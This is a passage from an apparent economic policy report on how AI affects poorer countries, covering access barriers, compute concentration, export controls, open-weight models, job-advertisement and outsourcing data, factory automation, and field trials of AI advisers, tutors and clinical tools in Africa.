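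Electricity is a bigger problem than the 89% suggests, because a household can have a connection and still lose power for hours every day. A phone can run on its battery during a power cut, but the local mobile mast may stop working. In 2024, about a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity, and 68% had no consistent internet access. About 900 million people in the region are offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. It also lists unreliable electricity, slow broadband and low adult literacy as the main obstacles in South Asia.

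Devices limit what people can do with AI, even when they have a connection. In poor countries, many more adults own a basic mobile phone than a smartphone. Some AI services work on basic phones. Ask Viamo Anything, for example, answers spoken questions over an ordinary call, so its users don't need internet access or the ability to read. With a voice service, a farmer can ask when to spray a crop but cannot send a photograph of a diseased leaf, and an accountant cannot get help with a spreadsheet.

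Illiteracy is becoming less of an obstacle to asking AI simple questions, but is still a serious obstacle to using it for office work. People who cannot read a contract will struggle to tell whether an AI has summarised it correctly.

According to the World Bank, the price of a fixed amount of output from a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in 2022 to a few cents in 2024. Free versions of the main chatbots are enough for many people. But a standard $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, which is a fifth of average income in a country at the top of the low-income group and about 0.3% in the United States. The most generous personal plans cost around $200 a month, which over a year is twice the average income in that low-income country. Irwin and colleagues warn of "agentic inequality", meaning differences in whether people can use AI agents, how good those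 agents are and how many each person can run. Cheap chatbots would do little to reduce this inequality if the best agents stayed expensive.

Firms in the World Bank's survey gave lack of knowledge and high cost as their main reasons for not adopting AI. A shop owner who has never seen a competitor use AI to manage stock has little idea how much it would help, even when the software is free.

Language affects both the price and the quality of AI. Companies usually charge software developers by the token, a short piece of text. The tools that split text into tokens were designed mainly around English, so the same text can cost far more in other languages. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) gives the example of a short greeting that took 27 tokens in English and 145 in Gujarati, a language with more than 50 million speakers in western India. The Gujarati version would therefore have cost a developer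 over five times as much. OpenAI's improved method cut the counts to 24 and 33, so the Gujarati version took less than 40% more tokens than the English one.

Models also make more mistakes in languages with little digital text. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on professionally translated exam questions in 2025, the model answered about 91% correctly in Spanish and about 81% in Yoruba, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*. That is about twice as many mistakes in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria. People may also find these mistakes harder to notice if they have no English source to check against.

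Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that people in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most speak languages with little digital text, use AI less even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. Better models can apparently raise use. On one common test, an OpenAI model from 2023 scored 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English, but one from 2024 scored only nine points lower. On a harder test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. AI use in Japan then grew by about a third between June 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft thinks better Japanese helped, though new features such as image generation arrived in the same period. Japan has a great deal of digital text and well-paid customers. Companies have less commercial reason to improve their models in Chichewa, Malawi's main language.

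A tool may fail for reasons unrelated to language. The World Bank describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye damage that rejected more than 20% of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting where its training images were taken. Local engineers could fix such problems, but the countries that need these engineers most have few of them.

### Where the compute, models and profits are

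Few countries produce advanced AI or the equipment behind it. The World Bank lists 17 leading publicly traded AI companies. At the end of 2025, 11 of them had their headquarters in the United States, two in China, two in South Korea and one each in Taiwan and the Netherlands. None was in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The leading private developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, are also American or Chinese.

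Poor countries cannot match the investment of the leading technology companies. The World Bank projects that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest about $775 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure. That is more than the entire 2025 output of Bangladesh ($458 billion), South Africa ($427 billion) or Pakistan ($408 billion). The gap in investment is even larger, because countries consume most of what they produce. South Africa invests roughly 15% of its output, or about $64 billion a year, in everything from roads to factories. The five companies' projected investment is about 12 times that.

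Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's data centres are suitable for AI. Someone in Lagos can still use a chatbot that runs in Europe, because text is easy to send by cable, but the location of data centres affects who earns the money and whose laws apply. Irwin and colleagues use "Compute North" for countries that have advanced chips and legal authority over them, and "Compute South" for countries that must rent them. A health ministry in the Compute South may have to send patients' records abroad for analysis, or go without the analysis if national law forbids the transfer.

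Most of the profits go to the same few places. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, made more than $100 billion in its financial year to January 2026. Its suppliers TSMC in Taiwan and SK Hynix in South Korea have also been extremely profitable. Profits are less certain for the companies that make the models. OpenAI and others have so far spent more than they earned, but the payments for using their models still leave the countries where the customers live.

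Poor countries can keep more of the income by building services on foreign models. If a Kenyan company sells an AI bookkeeping service for $100 a year and pays an American provider $15, it keeps $85 before other costs. This is why the World Bank advises most governments to adapt existing models rather than compete to build the largest ones. The advice makes sense on cost, but it depends on foreign suppliers continuing to sell.

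### Access as a political risk

The events of June 2026 tested that assumption. On June 12, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models, and customers went without them for 19 days. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. President Trump's executive order on AI that month describes a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now licenses models in practice.

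The withdrawal did not target any poor country, and the older models that stayed available would have been good enough for most chatbots in clinics or farm offices. The danger is greater for services that depend on the most capable models and have no substitute ready. An advice line that answered 10,000 questions a day using one of the withdrawn models would have left 190,000 questions unanswered over 19 days. Foreign governments also have little basis for judging whether models could be withdrawn again. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), from the news site The Information, reports that officials were still withholding details of the framework in early November.

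China may restrict access in a different way. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Pakistani telephone company could still send its customers' questions to a model in China, but might need Beijing's permission to install the same model in its own data centre. The draft would restrict the kind of access that gives foreign customers the most independence. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

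Companies also restrict their strongest models for safety reasons. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anybody can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but only approved organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can use Claude Mythos 5.2. The precaution is reasonable, because such a model could help criminals break into computer systems. But if poor countries' banks and hospitals, which often run old software, found it harder to get approval than American ones did, they would have weaker tools for finding flaws in their own systems.

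### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the best protection against losing access to AI. Once an Indian company has a copy, no foreign government or supplier can switch it off. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

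For nearly every use in a school, clinic or small firm, it hardly matters if open models are three months behind the best closed ones. The gap could matter more in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. A bank in Dhaka without access to the best closed models might have nothing better than its attackers, who can also download open models. A short lead could also become more valuable if AI made economic growth accelerate.

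Open models are free to download, but running them costs money. The World Bank estimates that models with up to 10 billion parameters, the internal values that store what a model has learned, can run on a phone or laptop without a connection. Those with 10 to 100 billion need a server, and larger ones need a data centre. The strongest open models are usually in the largest class. Kimi K2, released in 2025, had about a trillion parameters. A country with few data centres must therefore rent computers to run the largest models, although it can choose among competing suppliers and switch if one withdraws.

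Smaller models are easier to control and can be very good at a single job. A small model trained for the purpose beat a much larger one at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. Developers have adapted Meta's open Llama model to answer pregnant women's questions in Swahili, and Latin America's Latam-GPT also builds on a Meta model. Neither project had to pay to train a large model from scratch. India's Sarvam trained its own, which gives it more control but costs much more.

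This protection depends on companies continuing to publish their models. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models with open weights has been falling since 2020. China's draft controls exempt technology that is already public and would simplify licences for open-source exports, so Beijing does not seem to want to end the practice. But a country that relies on Chinese open models depends on Chinese companies for the next version. If they stopped publishing, it could keep using its old copy while users elsewhere moved ahead. India and Brazil, which have large software industries, could maintain and improve such a copy themselves. Malawi would find that much harder, and power cuts would still limit its use of AI even with open weights.

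## Employment and export data

Hiring for the work AI does best has slowed in South Asia, but exports of that work have held up. If AI were already reducing the advantage of cheap labour, companies would be hiring fewer people for this work in poorer countries, and those countries would eventually export less of it. Most of the evidence comes from online job advertisements, which researchers can count by occupation every month.

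### Job advertisements in 84 economies

The widest study is *Who Takes the Hit?*, a background paper for the World Bank's 2026 report. It covers 555 million job advertisements from 84 economies between early 2021 and mid-2025, according to a summary from AMRO (2026), a research office that monitors economies in East and South-East Asia. The researchers ranked occupations by how easily AI could replace the people in them, then compared the more replaceable half with the rest, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In high-income countries, advertisements for the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 5.8% relative to the others, and the gap grew over time. In low- and middle-income countries, the effect was much smaller and could not be statistically distinguished from zero.

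Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose advertisements for secretaries rise from 1,000 to 1,100 a month while those for electricians rise from 1,000 to 1,200. Advertisements for secretaries have then fallen by about 8% relative to those for electricians, even though their number has risen. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affects both occupations equally, such as a general recession.

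This design does not remove the effect of factors that hit replaceable occupations harder than others. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023, and technology companies, which employ many programmers, cut their hiring. The researchers therefore adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. They also adjusted for its overall exposure to generative AI, to separate jobs that AI could take over from jobs it could only assist. Liu, Wang and Yu had used a similar design on 285 million American job advertisements.

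The average for poorer countries may hide losses in some of them. Among countries with similar incomes, displacement was greater where more people used generative AI, had more schooling and spoke good English, and where the economy specialised in trading digital services. The same strengths helped India and the Philippines win work from abroad, so the insignificant average is more reassuring for Ethiopia than for the Philippines.

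The World Bank thinks displacement has been weaker in poorer countries mainly because they use AI less, which also limits their gains. It warns that the job advertisements do not fully represent those countries. It cites a separate study of China, where job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 showed clear displacement, especially in entry-level and high-wage jobs in larger, richer cities.

### The slowdown in South Asia

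The World Bank's two main estimates for South Asia are a 1.6% fall in job advertisements and a fall of about 20%. For the smaller figure, the Bank ranked 196,202 firms by how exposed their work was to AI, then compared a firm a quarter of the way up the ranking with one three quarters of the way up. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements fell by an estimated 1.6% more at the more exposed firm. This figure does not measure the change in South Asia's total job advertisements.

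The effect was larger at firms with more international connections than at local firms with no foreign customers. The Bank attributes this to the ease with which multinationals can move automated work to another country. The pattern is consistent with AI weakening labour arbitrage, but multinationals may also have reacted sooner to weak demand in the United States, and local firms have been slower to adopt AI.

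The 20% figure comes from comparing occupations. The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025) uses 28 million advertisements from August 2020 to February 2025. It scores each occupation on exposure to AI and on complementarity, meaning how far the work still needs a person because it involves, for example, face-to-face contact or responsibility for decisions. Doctors score high on both. Call-centre agents score high on exposure but low on complementarity. In simplified form, the Bank's equation is:

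ln yᵢₜ = βPₜXᵢ + oᵢ + mₜ

Here y is the number of advertisements for occupation i in month t, and X is the occupation's exposure. P is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The term o accounts for some occupations always having more advertisements than others, and m accounts for monthly changes that affect all occupations. A β of −0.22 would mean that each additional unit of exposure was associated with about 20% fewer advertisements after the release.

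| Comparison after ChatGPT's release | Relative change in advertisements |
|---|---|
| More replaceable occupations with others, high-income countries | −5.8% |
| More replaceable occupations with others, low- and middle-income countries | Small, statistically insignificant |
| More exposed firms with less exposed ones, South Asia | −1.6% |
| Most exposed and replaceable occupations with others, South Asia | About −20% |
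| Call-centre agents with machine operators, South Asia | −24% |

The 20% fall is relative to other occupations, according to the World Bank's press release (2025). Job advertisements for the most exposed occupations with little need for a person still grew by an average of 41%, compared with 96% for the least exposed. Lawyers, teachers and architects are also highly exposed, but advertisements for them grew about as fast as those for less exposed jobs.

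Young people with moderate schooling did worst. Entry-level jobs as exposed to AI as a software developer's grew 21% more slowly than those as exposed as an electrician's, while senior jobs showed no such difference. Demand also fell in exposed jobs that require only secondary education, but not in those that require a degree. Fairly few workers are at risk, since only about 7% of jobs in the region combine high exposure to AI with low complementarity with it, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*

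The 20% figure probably overstates AI's effect up to early 2025. The decline began immediately after ChatGPT's release, before most companies could have tested a chatbot. The equation also doesn't adjust for interest rates, and software developers, who are highly exposed to AI, were among the people technology firms had hired most eagerly in 2021. AI could still explain part of the fall. The Bank cites earlier research which found that Indian firms with more exposed staff reduced their hiring as older kinds of AI became available.

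Fewer job advertisements need not mean fewer jobs, because companies also advertise to replace people who leave. Infosys, one of India's largest software companies, reported that annual staff turnover fell from 28.4% in mid-2022 to 12.9% at the end of 2023. At those rates, a company with 1,000 staff would need 284 replacements a year at first and 129 later, so it could advertise 55% fewer jobs without reducing its staff. Software companies also recruit many graduates directly from universities instead of advertising, and one advertisement may fill dozens of posts.

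The South Asian data have further gaps. Nearly all the advertisements are for jobs in cities, most are in India, and they are heavily weighted towards white-collar work. Only 16% state a salary, so the Bank's wage estimates are less certain than its hiring estimates.

### Call centres and back offices

The slowdown was especially large in business services, which in South Asia are mostly back-office, IT and software work for foreign clients. After ChatGPT's release, job advertisements in the sector grew 35% more slowly than those for other jobs, and wages fell 8% relative to other jobs. Yet India's exports of technology services kept growing rapidly.

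The World Bank suggests two explanations for the slower hiring. Indian firms may be automating their own work, which would let them produce more with each worker and keep much of the gain in India. Or foreign clients may be automating work they used to send to India, which could push India out of the industry. Growing exports favour the first explanation so far. A later World Bank presentation (2026) links rapid AI adoption in South Asian outsourcing to a surge in exports and to job losses among younger workers with above-average skills.

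*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts call-centre employment worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in line with other white-collar work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing, a difference that a general slump in white-collar work would not explain.

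In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success or software and data work, where median pay rose by 7 to 13%. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Meanwhile, employment in Philippine contact centres and business process management rose by about 60,000, or 3.7%, in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports an industry association's count of 1.68 million full-time workers.

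The global decline and the Philippine growth can both be real, because AI can reduce the total number of jobs while cost-cutting companies move more of the remaining ones to poorer countries. Suppose an American company employs 100 call-centre agents in Ohio. If it replaces 60 of them with AI and moves the other 40 jobs to Manila, global employment falls by 60 while Philippine employment rises by 40. The Philippines would benefit from this shift only until companies had moved or automated most of the remaining jobs.

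Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is more optimistic. According to Fortune, he argues that if AI were displacing white-collar work on a large scale, the effects would show first in India and the Philippines, where unemployment fell between 2021 and July 2026. By his figures, Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but much of the growth came before generative AI, and unemployment can fall even when people who lose office jobs end up in worse work.

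In July 2026 the Philippine outsourcing industry's main association lowered its forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 and 2.14 million (Ammachchi, 2026, *The Philippine Paradox*). The low end is below the 1.9 million people the wider industry employed in 2025. The new revenue forecast is $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion, up from $40 billion in 2025 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). Both ends of the forecast imply that revenue per worker will rise by 11 or 12% in three years. If it stayed the same, even the lower revenue forecast would support about 2.06 million jobs, about 200,000 more than the low end of the employment forecast.

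AI is only one possible reason for the downgrade. The original target was unrealistic anyway, since it would have required employment to grow by 9.6% a year from 2025. Ammachchi dates the slowdown in hiring to the arrival of generative AI, but revenue growth slowed too, from 9.2% in 2023 to an expected 5% in 2025. Employment growth fell from 8.2% to 4.4%, so the gap between the two shrank from 1 percentage point to 0.6, which looks more like weaker demand than automation. In the forecast for 2026, however, the gap widens to 1.7 points, with revenue growing by 5.3% and employment by 3.6%. American politicians have also proposed laws to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad, and clients may delay expansion even if the laws don't pass.

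Job losses can also be hard to see in employment totals, which might still include workers on "floating status". Philippine employers may suspend workers this way for up to six months without formally dismissing them. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American outsourcing company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers. Former employees said in a complaint that this followed the loss of a contract with Verizon. In an industry survey cited in the Inquirer's *How AI is changing call centers in the Philippines*, 8% of firms reported cutting staff because of AI.

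Whether employment eventually falls depends on how much more work clients order. The Straits Times cites research in which AI assistance helped support staff solve 15% more customer problems per hour. At that rate, a company would need 13% fewer staff to solve the same number of problems, but just as many as before if lower prices led clients to order 15% more work. According to the World Bank, some studies find that AI increases the offshoring of services, some find no measurable effect, and others find losses on online freelance platforms. Freelancers may be affected sooner because clients can stop hiring them without waiting for a contract to end.

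### India's software companies

India's software companies had hired too many people before generative AI became useful to them. During the pandemic, foreign clients rushed to move their business online. Nasscom, the industry association, reported that in the year to March 2022 the industry's revenue grew by 15.5% to $227 billion and it added 450,000 workers. The three largest Indian-owned companies at the time, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Wipro, accounted for about 200,000 of them.

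The boom then ended. In the year to March 2024, revenue grew by 3.8% and the industry added 60,000 workers, according to Nasscom. TCS, Infosys and Wipro together reduced their workforces by about 64,000. Weak demand and earlier over-hiring were probably the main causes, because AI coding tools were still too limited to replace people on that scale.

Automation is a more plausible explanation for the fall in employment at TCS during 2025. Its workforce shrank by about 4%, from 607,354 in December 2024 to 582,163 a year later, while its quarterly revenue was nearly unchanged, at $7.54 billion and $7.51 billion. In July 2025 the company announced that it would cut about 2% of its workforce, mainly in middle and senior positions. Its chief executive denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason and blamed mismatched skills. A company can also do the same work with fewer people, without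 using AI, by dismissing some of the employees who are waiting between projects.

The industry as a whole was still growing. Nasscom estimated in February 2026 that revenue would reach about $315 billion in the year to March, up 6.1%, and that employment would rise by 135,000, or 2.3%, to 5.95 million. These totals include the Indian offices of foreign banks, retailers and technology companies, which have expanded quickly. An American bank may move work from TCS to its own staff in Bengaluru, which reduces jobs at TCS but keeps the work in India.

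Revenue growing faster than employment suggests rising productivity, but the comparison is only a rough guide to AI's effect, because revenue also rises when companies raise their prices or take on more valuable projects. In future, if clients demand that suppliers pass on savings from AI, revenue could stagnate even while Indian programmers produce much more software.

### Robots in rich countries and factories elsewhere

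Economists have more years of data on industrial robots than on AI. Erhan Artuc, Luc Christiaensen and Hernan Winkler, in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (2019), compared parts of Mexico whose exports competed to different degrees with robots in the United States between 2004 and 2014. One more robot per thousand American workers reduced growth in Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. The actual increase was about half as large, which implies a reduction of a little over 3%.

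American robots had no clear effect on total manufacturing employment in Mexico, but employment fell in areas where many people did easily automated work and rose in others. Marius Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020), which covers a longer period, 1990 to 2015, found that they substantially reduced Mexican employment, especially among machine operators with little education. Adriana Kugler and colleagues found that American robots also reduced employment and earnings in Colombia, with larger losses for women, older workers and people in small and medium-sized firms.

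Robots can also increase trade with poorer countries. In *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that rich-country industries that used more robots also imported more from the same industries in developing countries. A car maker that cuts its costs may sell more cars and so need more imported parts. In Spain, Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb found that firms that adopted robots were more likely to start buying from or investing in lower-income countries. Robots had no significant effect on firms that already did so.

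These results show a risk to work in poorer countries that competes directly with robots, but work that supplies robot-using factories may grow. They do not support the simple prediction that robots bring factories home. Trade policy has often mattered more than robots. Mexico overtook China as the largest supplier of American imports in 2023, partly because American tariffs on Chinese goods made Mexican goods more attractive.

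Adidas tried to move shoe production back to Germany and the United States with highly automated plants called "Speedfactories". In 2019 it announced that it would close both and use some of their technology at its suppliers in Asia. Most of its suppliers were already in Asia, with experienced workers and makers of materials nearby. The technology did not make up for those advantages at the time, though better robots could.

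### Garment factories in Bangladesh

Bangladesh's garment factories have automated some tasks but still employ millions of people. Sweater factories replaced many hand-operated knitting machines with computerised ones, and one worker can supervise several of these. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2018 that one sweater factory in Dhaka had replaced hundreds of knitters this way. Factories have also automated much of their fabric cutting. Sewing is harder to automate because cloth stretches, folds and slips, and a machine must constantly correct for these movements.

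A calculation with invented prices illustrates why knitting changed first. A $20,000 knitting machine that replaces four workers who each earn $1,500 a year saves $6,000 a year and pays for itself in a little over three years. A sewing robot that costs the same but replaces only one worker would take more than 13 years.

Bangladesh's clothing exports roughly doubled, from about $19 billion in the year to June 2012 to about $39 billion in the year to June 2025. The garment manufacturers' association put employment at around 4 million at both dates. Factories seem to have increased production without hiring many more people. The figures cannot show how much of the export growth came from automation, because prices rose and some factories switched to making more expensive clothes. The employment figure is also a rough estimate.

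An often-repeated forecast that automation could eliminate 60% of Bangladesh's garment jobs appears to come from a study published around 2019 by the ILO and a2i, a Bangladeshi government programme for digital services. The study estimated that 2.7 million of the country's 4.5 million garment workers could lose their jobs by 2041. The forecast was made before generative AI and covers two decades, so it is not an estimate of losses so far.

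An earlier ILO forecast, from 2016, is a reason for caution. It classed 88% of textile, clothing and footwear workers in Cambodia, and 86% in Viet Nam, as at high risk from automation, yet both countries remained major exporters and Cambodia's industry grew. The ILO was estimating what machines might be able to do over a decade or two, so the forecast could still come true. But, like an exposure index, it did not predict when factory owners would find the machines worth buying.

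### Exports of AI hardware

AI has also created demand for goods that some developing countries already make. The World Bank reports that AI-enabling goods, a broad category that includes chips, electronics and data-centre equipment, rose from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports by value. China was the largest exporter among them, followed by Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand.

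The work includes assembly, testing and construction, so it can employ people without university degrees. Such an industry also takes a long time to build. In Malaysia, Intel opened a chip assembly plant in Penang in 1972, and the area's suppliers and engineers have had more than 50 years to learn from such plants. A country without an electronics industry cannot quickly gain that experience. None of the five leading exporters is in Africa or South Asia.

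Export totals exaggerate how much the exporting country earns. If a Mexican factory imports $90,000 of chips and other components and assembles them into a $100,000 server, Mexico's exports rise by $100,000, but only $10,000 is left for Mexican wages, profits and taxes. Some of the profits may go to a foreign owner.

Data centres are another source of foreign money. In 2025 they received more than a fifth of worldwide investment in greenfield projects, which are built from scratch. Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten largest recipients. Much of the money buys imported chips, which limits the benefit to the host country. Construction can employ thousands of people, but a finished data centre needs few permanent staff. It also uses a lot of electricity, which may raise prices for other users if supply doesn't keep up.

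Developing countries are gaining some AI jobs in services too. Between January 2023 and March 2025, the share of South Asian job advertisements that listed AI skills rose from 2.9% to 6.5%, and these jobs paid 28% more than similar ones. About 84% of the roughly 3,600 AI start-ups that the World Bank examined in developing countries adapt existing AI for businesses or consumers. AI jobs usually require advanced technical education, so they will not easily replace jobs in call centres. In the first half of 2025, AI skills were also more than five times as common in job advertisements in high-income countries as in middle-income ones.

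### How soon losses would appear

Better AI may take years to affect employment statistics. A bank that signed a five-year outsourcing contract in 2024 could still be paying for call-centre staff in 2029, even if AI could do their work by 2026. Most of the advertisement data also end in the first half of 2025, when AI agents were much less capable. The small effects in poorer countries up to then are therefore weak evidence about the rest of the decade.

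Like exposure indexes, employment statistics miss the jobs a country never gets, such as those in a Nairobi office that a New York company decides not to open because it has automated its accounting. Researchers could look for this loss by asking companies about cancelled plans or checking whether outsourcing grows more slowly in countries new to it than it did in India and the Philippines at the same stage.

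Export and employment figures are most useful together. If exports grow while employment falls, a country's firms are probably producing more with fewer people, and its government can tax some of the gain. If both fall while foreign clients' businesses keep growing, those clients are probably automating the work themselves or moving it elsewhere. A fall in both would then be much stronger evidence that cheap labour was losing its value. In 2025, revenue and employment were still growing in both India's technology industry and Philippine outsourcing.

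## Field experiments in poorer countries

Employment and export data are mainly useful for testing whether AI will take work away from poor countries. It is easier to test whether AI will supply skills those countries lack, because researchers can run randomized trials of the tools.

### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether AI could replace the consultants that small firms cannot afford. They recruited 640 Kenyan business owners, from food sellers to car washers, and gave a random half access to an adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4 through WhatsApp. The trial ran from May to November 2023. Four in five owners had never used generative AI before, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

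On average, the adviser had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were equally large, the average gain would be about 2.5%, which is hard to detect among a few hundred small businesses.

The weaker owners differed from the stronger ones in the advice they chose to follow. They did not seem to ask worse questions or get worse answers. Suppose a food stall sells 100 meals a day at $1 each, and each meal costs 80 cents to make. A chatbot suggests cutting prices by 10% and, separately, selling breakfast at the bus station. If the owner cuts prices, the stall must sell 200 meals a day to make the same profit. An experienced owner might see this risk and try the bus station instead.

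This is a problem for the hopeful case, because owners needed some business sense to benefit from a tool meant to provide it. Newer models may make fewer bad suggestions, but their only information about the stall and its customers still comes from the owner.

### Tutoring in Nigeria and Ghana

AI tutors have had better results. In 2024 Martín De Simone and colleagues offered randomly chosen secondary pupils in Nigeria six weeks of after-school English lessons with a chatbot, supervised by teachers. The World Bank reports that these pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than others on a test designed for the trial. That test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, so their ordinary end-of-year exam is a better guide to what they learned. On that exam they scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil from 50th to about 42nd place in a class of 100.

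In Ghana, Owen Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils use by text message. About 1,000 pupils took part, and half of them used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. Their scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations more than the other pupils' scores, roughly a year of learning, and running Rori cost about $5 per pupil. Much of the gain may have come from the extra hour of mathematics each week, since the other pupils had only their normal lessons. Rori also relies on scripted lessons, so the trial was partly a test of well-designed exercises.

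In a review for the World Bank, Alegria Burneo and colleagues estimate the average effect of AI tutoring at 0.12 standard deviations after 30 sessions. They combined 17 estimates from six studies in five countries, including China and the United States. The Bank equates this effect with more than half a year of schooling, assuming that pupils in poorer countries take 4.7 years to learn one standard deviation's worth of material. By that conversion, Rori's pupils gained 1.7 years instead of one. The same effect converts to more years of schooling where pupils learn less in each school year. The average may also be too high, because small pilots with good results are more likely to be published.

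Chatbots can also harm learning. In Türkiye, pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot later did worse without it than pupils who had never used one. Many had let it do the exercises for them. A version with safeguards against this did less harm.

### AI support for clinicians

Kenya has few doctors, so clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, treat most patients in primary care. Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check their notes during each visit. It displays a green, yellow or red signal, and officers must read a red warning before they can continue.

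*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinical officers who had an AI decision-support tool with visits to officers who did not, 39,849 visits in all. The researchers worked for OpenAI, the county government and Penda, which runs the clinics. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those officers' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

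*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2025 randomized trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed patients more closely. It assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. These raw figures are misleading because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the busiest clinic, for example, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher.

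AI Consult may therefore have prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, on the central estimate. That would be good value, since the AI cost 4 cents per patient, or about $8 per failure prevented, not counting computers and training. Average spending on antibiotics was also 15 cents lower per patient. But Agweyu and colleagues could not rule out that the tool had no benefit for patients' health, and a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospital stays and deaths.

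An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 19.5% in full and a further 57% in part. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which probably left fewer mistakes for AI to catch. Rural public clinics make more mistakes, but they may lack the computers to run the tool or the drugs it recommends.

Two weeks is also too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri who credits AI Consult with catching an infant's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. If she had missed it, the child might have seemed well for the next two weeks.

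*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice with doctors' judgement at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 visits, one of 21 community health workers wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading comments from an AI model. A doctor examined and treated each patient separately. For 491 visits, the doctor then graded the original and revised plans in random order, without being told which was which. The AI never affected patients' treatment, so the study cannot show whether its advice would have changed their health.

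The health workers said the tool improved care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the doctors, who found mistakes in 64% of the original plans, saw no significant overall improvement in the revised ones. The number of tests that doctors thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

Abaluck and colleagues also tested patients for three common conditions. In the table, an unneeded test is one ordered for a patient who had no symptoms or tested negative.

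| Per 100 patients | Health workers alone | Health workers with AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded malaria tests | 52.2 | 48.3 | 22.4 |
| Unneeded urinary infection tests | 7.1 | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| Unneeded anaemia tests | 8.2 | 13.4 | 3.6 |
| Missed malaria cases | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Missed urinary infections | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Missed anaemia cases | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

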